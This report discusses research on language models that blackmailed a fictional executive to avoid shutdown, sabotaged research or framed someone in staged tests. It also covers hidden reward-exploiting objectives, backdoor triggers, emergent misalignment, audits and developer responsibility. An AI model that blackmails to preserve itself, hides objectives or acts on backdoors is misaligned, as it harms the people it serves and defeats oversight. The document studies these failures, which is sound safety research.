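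The blackmail happened in a staged test, in which a model handling a fictional company's email learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates don't measure how often models blackmail real people, because the researchers arranged the scene to put the model under pressure. Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour in actual use. A member of its alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the point of the test was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers.

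Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic found the behaviour in Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model in 2025. A year later, the company wrote on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If so, people who wrote stories about murderous computers, or essays warning about them, helped cause a small version of what they described.

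### Three explanations for the blackmail

The research behind that statement is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from three hypotheses:

1. The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally encouraging this behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as the training that improves a model's abilities.
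3. The safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had led it to predict an AI would do.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act by itself.

Anthropic's evidence against the first two hypotheses comes from training a smaller model. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public summary, reports that a scaled-down version of the company's safety training slightly reduced the misbehaviour and then stopped helping. If that training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate of blackmail should have gone up. This is good evidence against the first hypothesis but weak against the second, because the reinforcement learning in these experiments used only tasks that target harmlessness. The experiments would not have revealed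 a bad habit that a model picks up from reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as programming.

For the third hypothesis, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a test where it can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had shaped how the model plays a character called Claude more than how it plays AIs in general. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about other AIs from science fiction, but the test doesn't show where they came from.

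They also had a model write stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then put it through a generic round of fine-tuning. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories.

### What the remedies did

Anthropic's researchers tried several other changes to training. The first three rows of this table give Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The last row covers only blackmail and comes from a different set of experiments.

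| What they added to training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values and ethics | 22% | 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

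The first result is surprising because the examples closely resembled the test and all showed the right behaviour. The advice conversations worked far better, even though they looked much less like the test and totalled only 3 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action alone. When they left out the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

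Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, which partly explains their scores. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations, that they ran most of the experiments on small and mid-sized models, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work. They add that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

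### What the cure leaves open

The experiments show that Anthropic can change the model's behaviour by changing its training data, but not that text about evil AI caused the blackmail. Stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, just as a drug may prevent seizures whether the epilepsy came from a head injury or a faulty gene. Anthropic's report doesn't describe a direct test, which would have required the company to remove the text about evil AI, repeat the pretraining, apply the same safety training and see whether the blackmail rate fell.

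The blog post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes this criticism. ("Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.) The post accepts that pretraining probably had something to do with the blackmail, but says Anthropic's statement on X was more specific than that. In the discussion below the post, its author offers two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have learned from stories about people who blackmail each other and taken the role of the disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, many good examples could have outweighed the original cause.

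A commenter replies that the story experiment is still useful evidence, since it shows that expectations from pretraining can affect behaviour even after later training. The commenter is right, and the experiment makes the company's explanation more plausible, but it supports the explanation about human blackmailers just as well.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives that rival explanation some support. It describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice. None of the stories contains an AI. The researchers then had another model play a user who asked for help with unrelated topics, such as home safety or personal finance. When the user insulted the fine-tuned model, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model fine-tuned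 only on harmless stories. The model fine-tuned on the full set gave no harmful advice when the user stayed polite.

The model also copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive ones often mentioned crows, the model was more likely to mention bees. A story about a competent, courteous assistant who turns on his boss might therefore affect a chatbot more than one about a homicidal robot. The model was fine-tuned on small sets of stories, and pretraining on the whole web may work differently, but the experiment shows that a model can learn bad behaviour without reading about bad AIs.

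### Changing how the training text portrays AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran something close to the missing experiment on a smaller scale. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

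Each model then read descriptions of situations and chose between two actions for each, one of which was misaligned (for example, making a successor loyal to itself instead of to its developers). The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
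|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

So the portrayal of AI in pretraining does affect how a model answers, but it is less clear from the table how much harm the bad portrayals do. Adding millions of documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by only 6 points, and didn't raise it at all in situations the documents didn't cover. Filtering had a larger effect, but the filter removed general discussion of AI along with the sinister portrayals. Each question had two answers, so a model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time. The 45% figure may therefore reflect the lack of any settled preference more than a preference for misbehaving.

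Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary model, perhaps because later training can more easily suppress behaviour that the model has learned to recognise. But when they added the bad documents only late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted. Each condition had a single training run, and none of the models went through the reinforcement learning that companies now use.

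Later training can also overwhelm the effects of earlier training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following an egalitarian charter or by picking the cheapest. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. In new cases where the rules gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they changed just 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model trained on the changed examples still endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did.

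The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through it, but Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which such benefits tended to disappear as models trained to reason. Developers should therefore be slow to assume that a model's behaviour reflects its pretraining text, especially if they have trained it extensively since.

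### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of further training on narrow bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers on unrelated tasks were misaligned, up from none before the fine-tuning.

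A common explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. It can then get better at predicting harmful answers by acting more like a character who would give them, and such a character behaves badly on other subjects too. As evidence, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites the discovery of a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Researchers could increase or reduce emergent misalignment by strengthening or weakening this pattern. What the examples seem to reveal about their author also matters. Models that learned to write insecure code for explicitly educational purposes did not become broadly misaligned.

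If this explanation is right, pretraining and fine-tuning both contributed to the misconduct. The model learned the villain character in pretraining, but the character might never have appeared without the fine-tuning.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tried to find out which bad examples matter most. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out burning oil. Another model graded about 45% of the answers as misaligned. They then used influence functions to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the misalignment, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained the model, averaging the results over 12 runs.

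Removing a random fifth of the advice made almost no difference to the misalignment rate. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. The choice of examples had a larger effect when a model trained on only 5% of the advice. Its rate could be 60% or just 20%, depending on which examples were kept.

Even so, removing more than a thousand of the worst examples left most of the problem in place, and a model trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned. The most influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but Paulo and colleagues could not explain most of the difference. The influential examples also varied from model to model, and for career and educational advice, one model's scores were sometimes negatively correlated with another's. A developer therefore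 can't assume a dataset is safe just because it didn't harm someone else's model.

Other tracing studies report much higher accuracy on an easier problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, hid harmful examples among ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. Their method looks for training examples that resemble the bad answer in the model's internal activity and in how that activity would need to change to produce it. For Llama 2, 99.6% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were ones they had planted, compared with 42.5% for LESS, the best existing method. But they knew which examples were harmful, and those examples differed sharply from the rest. Nobody knows which examples led to the blackmail. The web contains countless stories about threatened machines and resentful employees, and each one probably has a tiny influence.

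### From cause to excuse

Suppose further research proves Anthropic right about the stories. Would the company then be less to blame? An argument that it would might go like this:

1. Text that portrays AI as evil caused the misbehaviour.
2. Other people wrote that text.
3. A developer is less to blame for misbehaviour if the cause is something other people did.
4. So the developer is less to blame.

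The third premise is false as it stands. A restaurant that serves oysters contaminated before delivery still chose the supplier and could have checked the oysters when they arrived. Whether it is to blame depends on what it knew and how careful it was. The third premise is more plausible if we add that the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen or prevented the effect, but then we need to know whether that was true.

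The developer selected the data. Nobody required Anthropic to pretrain on science fiction, and the Olmo team's choices show how much of the web a developer can discard. Even if a model's training excuses the model, it doesn't excuse the developer, who shaped the model as JoJo's father shaped JoJo.

It is harder to say whether the developer should have foreseen the misbehaviour. Stories about machines that resist being switched off are among the most famous in science fiction, and developers know that language models continue text in familiar ways. It was less obvious that safety training on chat would fail once a model could send emails. Kutasov and colleagues write that such training had been enough for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat. That is a reasonable partial excuse for not fixing the training sooner. But the excuse no longer holds once tests reveal the problem, and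 Anthropic's tests did so before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic then had to decide whether the model was safe enough to release with the safeguards it had, and knowing where the behaviour came from doesn't help to answer that.

Developers can also be expected to foresee more as researchers publish their results. The first team to discover that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it praise tyranny had good reason to be surprised. A company that fine-tunes a model on careless advice today, and tests it only on questions about careers, has much less excuse for being surprised when the model misbehaves on other subjects.

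The developer could also correct the behaviour, as Anthropic later showed, but this doesn't show that the correction was easy to find. The most obvious remedy, training on thousands of good examples, only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. We should be wary of the hindsight that made people judge Anna more harshly than Beth after the accident in the bath. We should judge the developer by what a careful developer would have tried with the knowledge available in 2025, and by how long it would have delayed the release to try it.

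Kutasov and colleagues' preferred explanation includes the gaps in Anthropic's own safety training. The company admitted the same on X, saying that its later training "wasn't making it worse" but "also wasn't making it better" (quoted in Vermes, *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*). If the company is right, this answers the accusation that it rewarded its model for blackmail. But it still failed to train the model out of blackmail, and it is responsible for that failure whoever wrote the stories.

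The data can sometimes be a good excuse. Li and colleagues also planted backdoors, examples that make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. After training on them, the models did what the attacker wanted in more than 99% of tests with the trigger. If a criminal hides such examples in a respected public dataset, and a developer who has screened the data and tested the model with reasonable care never finds the trigger, the criminal deserves the blame for what follows. The developer has an excuse because it had no fair chance of noticing, which is much harder to say about HAL 9000.

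### Blaming the authors

Many people who read Anthropic's statement concluded that writers had caused the problem. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* concedes that the company never explicitly blamed them, but criticises it for not correcting the impression. The post argues that this puts pressure on critics of AI companies to keep quiet. It responds that if stories could make an AI dangerous, a company that trained on them anyway would be the one endangering the world. Most of the writers had no idea that anyone would use their work this way. Vermes similarly accuses Anthropic of blaming humanity's collective output instead of accepting accountability.

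Writers whose work ends up in training data have a strong defence. A novelist in 1968 could not have foreseen that a computer would learn from her villain, and she has no control over which companies copy her book. Someone who publishes a warning about AI today can foresee that it may end up in training data, but the warning is useful to its readers, and its writer is no more at fault than someone whose medical leaflet quotes a myth to refute it. The developer can keep the text out of its data or add something to counteract it, while the writer can prevent the effect only by not publishing.

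Removing discussion of AI from the training data probably wouldn't work very well either. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing most of it was much less effective than keeping it and adding good examples. The post on hyperstition adds that a very capable AI wouldn't need stories to discover that avoiding shutdown helps it achieve almost any goal.

Anthropic's defenders reply that looking for a cause is different from looking for someone to blame. One commenter on the post points out that a developer needs to know where a problem came from to fix it. If rewards had caused the blackmail, Anthropic should have corrected the rewards, and stories about kind machines might only have hidden the damage. The commenter also thinks AI companies, not writers, should deal with any harmful text by filtering it out. This is a good defence of the research, which is mostly about repairs and doesn't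 try to excuse Anthropic, but a weaker defence of the statement on X, which presented the most speculative part of the diagnosis to a public that was likely to hear it as an accusation.

A developer owes an explanation after a harm, and that explanation may have to mention what other people wrote. If Model A's developer finds that the patients' forum led to the model's harmful advice, it should say so. It should also say that it chose to train on the forum, what it checked before release, and how confident it is that the forum was the cause.

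## Auditing a model with and without access to its training data

When a developer attributes its model's bad advice to a forum in the training data, outsiders usually can't check the claim, because they can query the model but can't see the data. How much this matters depends on what they are trying to find out.

### What answers alone can show

Suppose an auditor who knows nothing about Model A's training asks the model 5,000 realistic questions about stopping epilepsy medication, and it gives the harmful answer 100 times. The auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is between 1.6% and 2.4%. If the standard allows 1%, the model fails regardless of what is in its training data.

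Rare failures are much harder to measure. An auditor who sees no harmful answers in 3,000 independent conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million conversations without a failure. These estimates also apply only to conditions like the ones the auditor tested. The rate may be different in another language or when the model can use tools. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger for a backdoor will probably never set it off.

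An auditor who sees only a model's answers also can't tell where they came from. If the model solves a well-known problem, the auditor can't tell whether it remembered the solution, although writing new problems avoids much of this contamination problem. Finding out what to repair is harder, because the auditor may not discover that Model A's fault is in its data and Model B's is in its reward.

### A search for a hidden objective

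Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could discover an objective that a language model had been trained to conceal. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although it was not trained to do so.

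Four teams who knew none of this looked for worrying behaviour and tried to explain it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams combined prompts meant to provoke revealing answers, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The training data were especially helpful because the invented documents described the flaws outright.

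The experiment doesn't show how much access to the training data mattered by itself, since the fourth team lacked the parameters as well. Real training data rarely contain such a convenient explanation. For example, nobody had written a document saying that OpenAI's reward favoured goblins. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the objective found they could expose some of it by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. This required neither the training data nor access to the network's internals, though chat services don't normally let users do it.

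The best argument for giving auditors the training data is that the model exploited five flaws it hadn't been trained to exploit. An auditor who noticed too much chocolate in the recipes might have reported only a problem with recipes. The training documents listed all 52 flaws, so an auditor who found those documents would know where else to look.

### Finding the document behind an answer

Auditors may also want to trace a single answer to the document that supplied it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this with 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They trained nine language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and on rewritten versions of them. They also created lookalikes, which they call anti-documents, that keep an article's topic, name and much of its wording but omit or change the facts needed to answer questions about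 it. A search method that only detects resemblance will rank the lookalikes highly.

The researchers then questioned the models and compared 11 standard search methods with a new one, which they had trained on answers whose sources they knew. They measured how often each method ranked a correct source among its top ten documents.

| Type of question | Best standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
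| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The new method is clearly better, but it still fails to find the source of more than four in five answers to indirect questions. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the right document was always in the collection and the collection was tiny compared with real training data. An auditor working with ordinary web text wouldn't have thousands of answers with known sources to train on.

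Li and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused an answer, and they oppose using the scores to automatically assign legal or causal responsibility. This caution is sensible, especially because different attribution methods often disagree.

Even an auditor who finds the right documents may not know how to fix the model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish evidence that some data contributed to a behaviour from evidence that changing the data would help. In an experiment they describe, Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the documents that made a small model produce toxic text. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead kept the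 documents and penalised small clusters of harmful words during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. So an auditor who recommends a repair should ask the developer to test it.

### What developers have to publish

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers to post high-level summaries of the datasets behind any generative AI system released since January 2022, covering 12 categories of information. The categories include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). An illustrator could use a summary to find a dataset worth checking, but the law doesn't expressly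 require a searchable list of works, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, is trying to overturn the law. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, summarises its argument that datasets are valuable because they are secret, and that the law both destroys trade secrets and compels the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

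The European Union requires more detail. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. They must also disclose whether they trained on users' conversations or on text from other models. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. The notice set August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

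These summaries provide much less information than access to the data would. A developer reports the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could both choose it even if one used thousands of times as much text as the other. The European Commission doesn't require the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works, and it deliberately lets developers keep their methods of selecting data and training models confidential. Model A's summary might name the patients' forum, but it wouldn't show that 10% of the relevant examples recommend stopping medication. Model B's summary might mention human feedback without showing that the reward favoured cheerful replies.

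The summaries are meant mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so they may serve that purpose well and still be of little use for diagnosing a model.

### What the evaluators inside the companies can see

A developer can show an auditor information that it won't publish. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and says the company will instead give evaluators deep access to its information. METR should therefore be able to see at least some information about training, though not necessarily the data themselves.

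The public may learn much less than the evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know they are relying on its judgement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they shouldn't rely on it much, because some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges the ties, and a financial auditor with similar ones might well have to withdraw.

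OpenAI has been more explicit about training data. In November it announced agreements with four outside organisations, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its statement that assessors may receive training and evaluation data if their work requires it. What they get varies:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developer. It has six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI has promised them "relevant training data" and records of changes made during training.
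- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can see answers that the model produced during training and test saved versions of the model from different points in the run.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

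Some evaluators may see training data, but only within an agreed scope. That could be enough for some faults. If a reward has encouraged a bad habit, the model's answers during reinforcement learning are a better place to look for the cause than billions of web pages. But a team that can't look outside its scope may miss a cause that nobody suspected when agreeing on the scope.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far more restrictive than that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet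 for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale researchers had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

### Whether the extra access is worth it

Access to the training inputs can help an auditor predict failures as well as explain them. Suppose the auditor of Model A reads the forum and finds that its members also tell each other to stop taking insulin. The auditor should then ask the model about diabetes. Model B's medical texts contain nothing like that, but in its preference data, people rewarded cheerful replies. Its auditor should try other questions with unwelcome answers, such as whether a painless lump needs a doctor's attention. Both auditors still have to ask the questions, because a model may not have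 learned everything its training encouraged.

Training records also allow fairer comparisons between developers. A small company working in a language with few reliable medical texts may take more care than a large one and still release a worse model, and failure rates alone wouldn't reveal that care. But an auditor can't tell from the data alone who was careful, as the misleading ratios for Models A and B showed. The auditor also needs to know what each company tested, what it found and what it did next. Old emails and frank conversations with engineers may be more useful for this than a copy of the training data, so the limits on talking to OpenAI's employees are a serious problem.

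One objection to giving auditors the data is privacy. Training data can include people's conversations with chatbots, and those people may not want auditors to read them. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the data on their own computers and letting auditors run searches that return counts or short extracts. Auditors are less likely to notice something unexpected this way, so they may sometimes need to read more.

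Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publication than to confidential access. xAI's competitors could learn from a public description of its datasets, but not from an auditor who keeps the details private. However, the public then can't check the auditor's reasoning, as with METR's redacted evidence.

Cost can be a good reason to audit a model without its training data. An auditor who only needs to know whether a model gives a harmful answer in more than 1% of conversations should usually spend the money on testing more conversations. Searching the training data makes more sense once a model has failed, or when a failure would be too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

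A good explanation can also make a bad result sound better. A developer could truthfully advertise that Model A gives the harmful answer at only a fifth of the rate in its training data. A patient reading this might not realise that the model is still wrong in one of every 50 conversations. Auditors can guard against this by deciding whether a model passes before they look at its training history, and by putting the failure rate first in their report.

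### Certifying the model and assessing the developer

A driving examiner fails a learner who runs a red light, even if the learner had a terrible instructor. The authorities might investigate the instructor, but they still don't give the learner a licence. Certifying that a model is safe enough should work the same way. Models A and B both fail a 1% standard, so neither should be certified, regardless of which had worse training data or whose developer tried harder.

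Training history can still affect whether a model is certified, because it is evidence of how dangerous the model might be. Suppose two models each give no harmful answers in 3,000 test conversations, but one learned from data full of harmful advice that later training only suppressed. Both models must meet the same standard, but the auditor has more reason to doubt that this one does, and could reasonably require more tests of it, including some designed to bring the harmful advice back.

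Assessors of a developer check whether it chose its training inputs carefully, looked for likely failures and responded properly to what it found. A developer can do all of this and still have to withhold a model that isn't safe enough. Another might barely test its model and happen to get a safe one, which can deserve its certificate even though the developer deserves criticism for how it worked.

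## Dividing responsibility between developers, data sources, users and the model

An auditor can refuse to certify a model without deciding who is responsible for the harm it has already done. Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks a clinic's chatbot, which runs on Model A, whether she can stop her medication. The chatbot tells her she can, she stops, and she has a seizure. The developer trained the model, members of a patients' forum wrote the posts it learned from, the clinic put it on a website, and the woman followed its advice. Some philosophers worry that nobody is responsible in a case like this, while at least one thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible.

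### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which no one is responsible. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If you burn your house down with a candle, that is your responsibility, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's.
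3. A machine that learns changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. We can't simply give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the work we need.

Matthias describes a Mars rover that stores what different kinds of terrain looked like and how hard they were to cross. The rover drives into a hole, though nobody on Earth told it to. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also describes a robot pet that injures a child after learning that galloping saves battery power.

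The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weak one. Someone who can't predict a particular failure may still know how often failures happen. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A brewer who knows that 2% of his bottles explode is responsible for selling them, even though he can't tell which ones will explode. Model A's developer is in the same position if it knows, or could easily have found out, that the model gives the harmful answer in 2% of conversations. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote about lifts that learn, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning.

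The argument also works best for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, like the rover and the robot pet. An ordinary language model's parameters don't change after release, so the developer can test the same model that patients will use.

That leaves failures that careful testing wouldn't have revealed. Matthias describes an older kind of accident in which nobody is responsible either. A technician steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to reach it, and loses it in a hole. We don't look for a culprit, and society bears the loss. If that is acceptable for the rover, Matthias needs to explain why it isn't for a chatbot. One possible reason is that the woman with epilepsy never agreed to bear the risk and somebody else was making money from it. But that is a reason to compensate her, which we can do without finding anyone to blame.

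### Answerability without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, agrees that the people behind an AI system may lack the control and foresight that blame requires, but thinks they are still responsible in the sense of being answerable. On this view, someone is answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

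Bernard Williams's blameless lorry driver meets both conditions, since every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting people. He owes the child's parents an answer even if they already know that he took every care. He can simply say that he did his best and failed. The answer doesn't have to be a technical explanation, which matters for AI because a developer may never find out exactly why its model gave a certain answer. The developer can still explain why it released the model and what it tested first.

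Kiener's argument starts from John Gardner's idea that if you had a reason to do something and didn't do it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who should have taken the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver whose precautions failed still has to respond to the obligation they were meant to meet. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would treat the family with contempt, and he avoids this by answering to them.

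Kiener doesn't claim this is a proof. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so he denies that the driver is answerable. Shoemaker could say that the driver merely owes the family some kindness. But a passenger in the cab owes them kindness too, and it would be odd for the parents to demand that the passenger account for the death. Kiener can explain this difference between the driver and the passenger more easily than Shoemaker can.

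If people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault, many people can be answerable for the same harm. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan are both answerable for it. Kiener quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility isn't a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If a tester or a regulator also contributed, Carol would be no less answerable. However, people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be right to ask them first.

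Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. This abundance is also a problem, because we can't question everyone who contributed and it seems unfair to pick out a few. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. If the head of a project publicly takes responsibility, it is fair to hold her to it.

The problem seems smaller when one of the contributors is a company. The woman with epilepsy can ask the clinic and the developer instead of tracking down hundreds of engineers, and the developer can question its own staff and suppliers. Starting with the developer isn't arbitrary, because it made most of the decisions about training and has the records.

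### A developer that took every reasonable care

Suppose a third developer hires neurologists to check its medical data, removes the dangerous posts they find and tests the finished model on thousands of questions. The model still gives the harmful answer to one rare phrasing that no tester thought of. A man uses that phrasing, stops his medication and has a seizure.

Matthias would say that nobody is responsible, which is correct if that means nobody is to blame. Kiener would say that the developer is answerable, because it helped cause the seizure and was obliged to guard against dangerous medical advice. These verdicts are compatible, since the developer owes the man an answer but has given him no grounds for resentment.

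Kiener's two conditions also help to decide which of the people who supplied the data are responsible. What those people owed to others matters more here than how much their documents influenced the model. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has some obligation to guard against the harms it might do. A company that sold the developer medical texts and promised that doctors had checked them clearly had such an obligation, while a novelist whose villain ends up in the training data did not. Forum members are harder to classify, because someone who posted that it is safe to stop epilepsy medication had an obligation not to mislead readers with epilepsy, and the man suffered exactly the harm that such a post risks, but the advice reached him through a model the poster had never heard of. If the neurologists missed that post and it made a difference, the poster may be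 answerable, and perhaps to blame for recklessness towards the forum's own readers.

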